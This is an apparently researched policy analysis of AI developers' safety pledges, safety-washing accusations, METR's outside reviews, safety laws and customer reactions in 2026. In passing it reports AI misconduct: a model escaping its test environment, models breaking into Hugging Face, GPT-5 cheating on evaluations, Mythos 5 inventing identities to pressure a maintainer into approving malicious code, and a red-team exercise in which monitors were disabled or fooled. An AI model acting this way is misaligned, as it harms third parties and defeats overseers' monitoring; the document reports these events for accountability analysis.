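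### Whether an announced revision breaks a promise

Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before it reached the levels it thought it couldn't manage. On a strict reading, it therefore broke no promise, because it had not yet reached the point at which it had promised to pause. It had also always said the policy would change over time.

That defence works only if the original promise was nearly worthless. People valued the pledge to pause because it was supposed to bind the company even when pausing would hurt its interests. If a company can withdraw a pledge once it sees that harm coming, the pledge was only a forecast of what the company would want to do. Employees, customers and legislators who relied on the pledge before 2026 had a weaker assurance than they thought, whether or not anyone deceived them.

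Announcing a revision is still better than secretly ignoring the old policy, because outsiders can compare the two versions and complain. But the option to revise also limits how much any future pledge can constrain a developer. Suppose Corvale would lose 1,000 if caught breaking its pledge, but only 50, from bad press, if it announced a weaker pledge first. It will then keep the pledge only when it would lose less than 50 by doing so. In the terms used earlier, *F* can't be larger than the loss from announcing a revision.

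A history of revisions also makes it less likely that a pledge will still exist when it matters. If a company has a 30% chance of dropping a pledge each year, the pledge has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of lasting three years. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges Anthropic's employees to ask whether its leaders would keep their promises if doing so meant falling behind in the race. After version 3.0, an employee would be unwise to assume that the leaders would keep them.

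But companies that expect scorn for admitting that a promise was unrealistic will make vaguer promises, or none, much as heavy penalties for greenwashing lead some firms to say nothing about their environmental record. It would be better to slow revisions down than to shame companies for making them. If a weaker policy could take effect only a year after it was announced, or needed the consent of someone outside management, a company couldn't use it to avoid a decision it faced this month.

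### Pauses without a pledge

Developers paused more in 2026, after weakening their pledges, than they are publicly known to have done while the pledges were strong. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September and also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it would also take unauthorised actions.

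On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company said that no incident had prompted the decision. It also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*.

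Six weeks is a real sacrifice if Amodei is right that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, since it is nearly half of a three-month lead. However, outsiders can't easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when training would otherwise have begun, or whether the chips and data would have been ready. The company also kept selling its existing models. The headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) made the delay sound bigger than it was. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) correctly described a delay to training.

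OpenAI said a few hours later that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. Two leading developers slowing down in the same month is some evidence that competitors won't always carry on. But a short delay with a planned end is much less demanding than the 2023 pledge, under which Anthropic would have had to wait until its safeguards were ready.

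Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause, calling stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, though Anthropic alone would make that judgment.

### Accusations against Anthropic, and its replies

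Twelve days before the delay became public, the coalition that the Center for AI Safety joined published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence attack on Anthropic's safety branding. Its signatories criticise the race to build self-improving AI and say that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" after weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, several people who want AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up.

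The Center for AI Safety was more specific in its own announcement. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The accusation about the pledges is partly right. Anthropic did drop them, and it continued to present itself as unusually careful. But the statement's signatories say that it "quietly" weakened them, which is a poor description of version 3.0. Anthropic announced that change in a long post listing what had gone wrong with the old policy. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's competitors are in the same race, but they object that Anthropic, unlike the others, uses a reputation for safety to its advantage. Tegmark signed the statement, although his institute gives Anthropic its highest grade.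 These positions are consistent because that grade is only a C+.

Amodei had answered many of these points in October, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Calvin had listed nine things he thought inconsistent with a company worried about catastrophe, including version 3.0, huge purchases of computing power and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the hacking incidents on a misconfiguration. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other things better, including the letter.

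Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular in Washington, filtered biology questions so strictly that it annoyed customers, and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. It had also held back Mythos, for four months by his count (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). These are costlier signals than a policy document. But Amodei chose the list, just as Calvin chose his, and nobody has counted the decisions that neither of them mentioned. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but suspects that circumstances forced some of the decisions.

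The lobbying charge is harder to answer, because a draft bill leaked. It would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal form, and that it didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this unconvincing, because people normally assume that a company circulating a bill is asking for what is in it. Private drafts are useful evidence because companies don't write them for the public. This one was weaker than the position Amodei was taking in public by November, although his proposals for slowing development were newer than the draft.

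Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, makes a different complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He accepts for the sake of argument that a company might build dangerous technology because it can do so more safely than others, but says it would then have to do everything in its power to change the situation that forced it to race. He thinks Anthropic's leaders instead play down the danger when interviewers ask about it directly. Amodei answers such critics with the idea of a race to the top. He says that when he hires people who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own recollection.

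### Sincere belief and commercial advantage

In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic really believes it is uniquely worried about powerful AI, and that this belief lets it justify almost anything that also helps its business. He thinks critics who accuse the company of cynicism are mistaken.

Thompson's examples come from the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including that of corporate customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to catch people getting round its safeguards and wouldn't train models on it. It also planned to make Fable secretly worse at helping people build competing AI models, arguing that other developers might be less careful. After criticism, it had Fable openly pass such requests to an older model instead. Thompson calls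 it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that policies based on safety keep turning out to be good for business.

Thompson doesn't think anyone is lying, so the argument isn't quite a charge of safety-washing. In some ways it is more worrying, because a rising risk of exposure may stop people from making a claim they know is false, but gives them no reason to stop making one they believe. The argument is also hard to test, because a sincere company and a cynical one would have announced the same policies. Thompson leaves little room for the cases on Amodei's list where safety and profit seem to have conflicted.

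It helps to ask whether a company could have got the same safety benefit without the commercial one. Thompson points out that Anthropic could have stored customers' data with a third party, which would have let it investigate misuse while making it harder to use the data for training later. There was also a safety argument for keeping the restriction on AI development secret, because users can more easily work around a limit they know about. Anthropic lost some of whatever protection the secrecy provided when it ended it, which suggests that customers' complaints mattered more to it than the original argument did.

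### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI has faced similar accusations for longer. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported the following May, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, saying it was spreading the work across its research groups. Outsiders can't check how a company allocates its computing power, and the reported shortfall became public only because insiders talked.

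More recent critics have contrasted Altman's warnings with his position as head of OpenAI. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A few weeks earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they had an "extremely strong case" that people would stay in control (EconoTimes, *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, 2026). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, suggested sarcastically that Altman himself could do something about it. OpenAI answers that progress also brings benefits and that the limits should apply to everyone.

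A shortage of computing power makes OpenAI's motive harder to judge. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that while Altman was discussing a pause, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it didn't have enough computing power for existing ones. A company with such a shortage loses less by slowing its training, since it can use some of that computing power to serve customers. The pause was therefore a weaker signal than the same pause from a company with computing power to spare, though this doesn't show that OpenAI's concern was false.

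The main accusation against Google DeepMind is that it published safety information too late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a detailed safety report more than a month later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. Both positions were defensible because the commitments required transparency but set no deadline for it after a release.

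xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published results the following month. Hendrycks also runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement against Anthropic. His link with a competitor is worth knowing about, though it has no bearing on whether the statement is true. xAI has drawn fewer accusations of safety-washing than Anthropic, probably because it has made less of being safe. A company that promises little has little to betray, so counting such accusations would be a bad way to compare companies.

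### Telling safety-washing from honest revision

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of what each company knew when it changed a policy. If Anthropic's managers rewrote a threshold and its testers then found that a model was close to the old one, the revision was probably honest. If the test results came first, it looks more like an attempt to avoid the old threshold. Some published dates are suggestive, such as Anthropic narrowing its security standard eight days before it first had to meet it, but they don't show when the discussions began.

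A company that changed its rules because it was learning would sometimes find them too weak and tighten them. If tightening and loosening were equally likely, eight loosenings in a row would happen by chance only once in 256 times. They may not be equally likely, because a company that began with unrealistic promises would loosen most of them in good faith. But it would probably still tighten its rules in areas, such as hacking, where its models had behaved worse than it expected.

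Most companies explain their weaker pledges by saying they can't stop alone. A company that means this should be willing to stop if others do. It could pledge to pause whenever named competitors did, with inspectors to confirm it, and would lose no ground by keeping its word. Amodei and his colleague Jared Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to work out ways of slowing frontier development, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*. Amodei and Altman have also both proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before exceeding certain capability levels. The companies' explanation becomes much easier to believe if their lobbyists ask for the same requirement in private, but competition was probably an excuse if the lobbyists work to delay or dilute such rules.

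## Outside reviews and legal checks of developers' own assessments

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's claims about its own safety against the private records behind them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did so at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, a measure that determines whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds.

### METR's check on Anthropic

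In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it was adding to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the figure used in the threshold. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

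Anthropic's public report described the acceleration as "less than two". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was true on its own central estimate, but people who read only the public version could not tell that the company was very close to its threshold. In its review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

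The review came out on 5 November alongside a much larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

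The main evidence METR could publish comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that including other companies' models gives 1.4. Most of the team settled on roughly double, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. AP (2026), writing for the general public, described development as happening "around twice as quickly" and omitted the range.

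METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, so without it Anthropic would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Even an exact figure of 2 wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's baseline was a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's best earlier pace was 1.2 times its pace in that period, METR's figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version, still thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

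Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR didn't endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

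The reason for the redactions is believable, since competitors would like to know which research methods had worked. But the redacted evidence would also help the public judge how much faster progress might become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the study at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. That would largely address the concern about competitors, because legislators can read a document without publishing it.

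Outsiders can at least check whether published estimates agree. Cotra reasons that AI progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so doubling its overall pace would require AI to make methods improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times, and by more once researchers have used up the easy ideas. Cotra's final estimate for labour is about ten times. Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement is weak evidence, because different assumptions would change Cotra's figure a lot and METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

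Partway through the study, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the result would have been bad. It does leave outsiders unable to check how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety, a resource OpenAI promised its own safety team in 2023 and reportedly never delivered.

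At the start of November, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its study, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace as well as its expectations of future models. The study may have led Anthropic to make the change sooner, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

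In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence about risk. METR also said the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR measured six months later. But Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

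### Reviews of OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has also let METR examine its work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" meant to show that the test results weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system read the model's reasoning. This review suggested that GPT-5 wasn't deliberately underperforming, but found many cases of cheating. OpenAI wrote the checklist answers itself, but a precise false answer to a named evaluator is riskier than a vague boast, because any employee who knows the truth can contradict it.

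METR has tested both companies' internal monitoring, which is meant to catch AI agents that misbehave. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a rogue model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The researcher would have been caught almost immediately if Anthropic had also monitored their notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

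METR and another group, Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system during a three-week exercise. Their findings cover the system as it was up to 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered the risk that AI agents used inside the companies could operate outside their control. The terms let a company that disliked how the pilot was going leave without the public finding out. Nobody appears to have published a review of Google DeepMind's own safety reports comparable to METR's reviews of Anthropic's.

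METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in assessing risk. The list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which all received failing grades in the Safety Index. Voluntary review seems to cover mainly the companies with better grades, although openness to reviewers also helps a company earn a better grade.

Government institutes usually test the model instead of checking the company's argument about it. These tests can go wrong too. Anthropic said that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm.

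### Access, payment and the right to publish

METR's terms have varied a good deal between reviews. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

| Review | What METR worked from | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Its own tests, the model's reasoning, OpenAI's checklist answers | OpenAI had to approve it |
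| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of testing | Anthropic could edit it, subject to METR's approval |
| Misalignment chapter, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

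Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power, but it redacted most of the key evidence from the November study. Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the October review, had read only the risk report, so they had less to reveal. A reviewer with better access sees more that the company won't publish, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of the reviewer's freedom. Redactions also vary in importance. Sato of METR said the cuts to the GPT-5 evaluation, including details of the checklist, did not affect its conclusions.

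A company's veto over publication matters more, because readers never see the blocked reviews. If half of all reviews were unfavourable and companies blocked 60% of those, 50 favourable and 20 unfavourable reviews would be published out of every 100 written. Favourable reviews would then make up 71% of those published, instead of 50%.

In November, METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. This lets readers detect concealment, which is the condition Milgrom's salesman theorem requires, and discount the conclusions accordingly. But reviewers don't always examine whether the company was right to withhold something. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said it hadn't examined this for the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February report.

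Under an earlier arrangement, METR could read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Even then, METR warned that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access for evaluators in October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them. It has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners.

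Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects that comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. But *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

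METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the November study, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is evidence that it doesn't only say what Anthropic wants to hear. Even so, METR could report only on the records it saw.

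Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. It has engaged Accenture, a consultancy with a business group that sells Claude to clients. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has an interest in customers trusting Claude. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

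### What the safety laws punish

Since January 2026, developers can be penalised under California's SB 53 for some false or misleading statements about themselves. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a frontier model must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part. It may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

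Companies still choose the thresholds, tests and safeguards. They can also weaken a framework, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. If Corvale promised a week of testing by two engineers and did exactly that, it would comply with the law. If it promised a month and did the same week of testing, it would break the law, even though its models would be just as safe.

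SB 53 may do more good by making exposure more likely. It protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that redact a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it close to California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

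The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse, as Meta did, must show it another way. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and in most cases the Code calls for an independent evaluation. Signatories still set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

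Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the offences include giving the Commission misleading information. No such fine appears to be public yet.

### The complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI had treated as High for hacking. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level, and that OpenAI released it without them.

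OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no definitive evidence that this one could. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating, and no enforcement action over the complaint appears to have been made public since.

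The dispute shows how an unclear framework can protect the company that wrote it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. The good-faith exemption could also help OpenAI. A court would probably want to know how OpenAI's staff understood the passage before the release, but outsiders can't learn that from the published text.

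### Consumer protection and securities law

Ordinary laws against deceptive advertising also cover claims about AI safety. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of overstating what the scanners could detect. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but paid no fine. Texas settled that year with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its clinical software produced severe errors less than once in 100,000 times. The state thought the figure was probably inaccurate, but Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing.

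Both companies had made claims precise enough to test. Courts usually treat vague self-praise as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on, so Corvale's claim to be "industry-leading on safety" would be hard to challenge. No regulator appears to have penalised a frontier developer for overstating its safety practice.

Investors have had more success. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned shareholders that security problems could hurt its business, but didn't mention that it had already found a flaw exposing users' data on its social network, Google+. Shareholders sued, a federal appeals court let much of the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The case gives companies good reason to update a phrase like "may imminently meet" once they believe the event has happened.

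A prospectus carries stricter liability than most corporate statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses if the registration statement for a share offering contained a material falsehood or omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated properly. This gives the banks' lawyers a reason to question safety claims before the company publishes them.

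Opinions are harder to challenge than statements of fact. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 Omnicare decision, a statement such as "we believe the risk is low" is misleading mainly if the company didn't believe it or left out important facts about its basis. Securities law also protects only investors' money, so if Corvale hides a danger to the public and its share price never falls, shareholders have nothing to recover.

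Rapid AI self-improvement may attract investors and alarm the public, so a developer might want to exaggerate it to investors and play it down to everyone else. That is difficult when both groups can read the prospectus and the developer's public statements, and investors can sue over what the prospectus says.

To compare these penalties, suppose Corvale has grown into a frontier developer with annual revenue of $10 billion and raises $10 billion by selling shares. It falsely claims to have completed a safety test. If the false claim were exposed, Corvale would pay the maximum fine and its shares would fall 5% below the offering price.

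| Law | Cost if exposed | Expected cost with a 10% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | $30 million |
| Securities Act | $500 million | $50 million |

Under the earlier condition, each law deters the lie only if its expected cost to Corvale exceeds what the company gains from being believed. A single corporate contract could be worth more than $100,000, so California's fine alone would deter little. The expected costs are probably lower than the maximum penalties, since regulators seldom impose the maximum and someone who exposes a false claim still has to prove it in court. However, a state could count several violations, and bad publicity would add to the cost.

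An embedded evaluator could raise the chance of exposure. At a 50% chance, the expected cost would be $250 million under the Securities Act but only $500,000 under SB 53. To have this effect, the evaluator would have to be free to tell regulators what it found, including anything the company had redacted from the public version.

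## How customers, employees and investors respond to safety reputation

Apart from fines, neglecting safety costs a developer money only if people react to it, for example if customers leave, employees resign or investors sell their shares. Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses, and that it could lose customers if they stopped seeing it as safety-focused.

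Anthropic's IPO filing also warned that the company's safety stance could drive people away. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage about "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Some of this had already happened. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) recounts that by June the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the White House had shut down its flagship models. However, companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions. The sentence about customers shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought it could lose customers, but not how many customers care.

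### What buyers respond to

Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where a mistake would be serious. In the interviews, the labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well a system worked.

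But nobody in the survey had to pay extra for the labelled product or give up a better one. The participants also couldn't check the audit. A careless developer with the same label would presumably have gained just as much trust, so a label rewards good practice only if the certifier rejects careless developers.

Large companies should be harder to fool than the public, because they have security staff and a lot of money at stake. They also matter more to Anthropic. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers. He is in a position to know, but he also has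 a commercial interest in saying so.

Other accounts explain Anthropic's success without reference to safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. Its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI among those customers in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. The newsletter *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports that Ramp's economist thought the lead might not last, for three reasons concerning cost and quality of service. Uber, for example, had already spent its whole 2026 AI budget on Claude.

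Customers complain when the product gets worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described a revolt in April over Claude's performance. Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to disappointing models and a strong competitor, but also mentions Fable's data retention rule, which Anthropic introduced to catch misuse. If this is right, a safety measure lost Anthropic some business.

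Safety reputation could still have a useful effect, because a few careful customers may be enough. Suppose Corvale has annual revenue of $10 billion, and customers who bring in 2% of it would leave over a missing safeguard. Omitting the safeguard would lose Corvale $200 million a year, which would pay for a good deal of testing. Nobody would notice those customers in an adoption index, so finding them would take contract records or an experiment that offered buyers two assistants with the same price and performance but different safeguards.

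### The dispute with the Pentagon

Shortly after President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", it lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February 2026 for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI then agreed to replace it on classified work. By Saturday, Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

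*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. ChatGPT uninstalls nearly quadrupled on the Saturday, and its one-star reviews rose by 775%.

Percentage changes over a single day can make a small loss of customers look large. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell only 2% from the previous week, although visits to its website fell by 17%. Worldwide, its mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's.

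The effect seems to have lasted, if the dispute caused it. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts Claude's share of American daily users of chatbot apps at 1.5% in January and 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. But other events in those months could also explain the change. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ChatGPT's plan to show advertisements, and these pushed Claude into the top ten apps, according to the Free Press Journal. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* credits new products and marketing as well as the dispute. Anthropic had also released a tool that made switching from another chatbot easier.

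Claude's rank in Apple's app store gives a rough idea of the timing. The app rose from 124th on 28 January to first on 28 February, but it had already gained about 100 of those places by 22 February, five days before the contract was cancelled. The cancellation therefore can't explain most of the rise in rank. It may explain more of the rise in downloads, since the last twenty places are probably the hardest to gain. News of the dispute was already spreading by 22 February, so it may have contributed to the earlier rise.

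Payment records suggest that both Anthropic and OpenAI gained paying customers. An analysis of card transactions by 28 million American consumers found that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), a June update in The Next Web, put growth since January at only 75%, so either the two figures use different baselines or some of the new subscribers had left. OpenAI also kept adding paying customers quickly after the removals, according to BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*.

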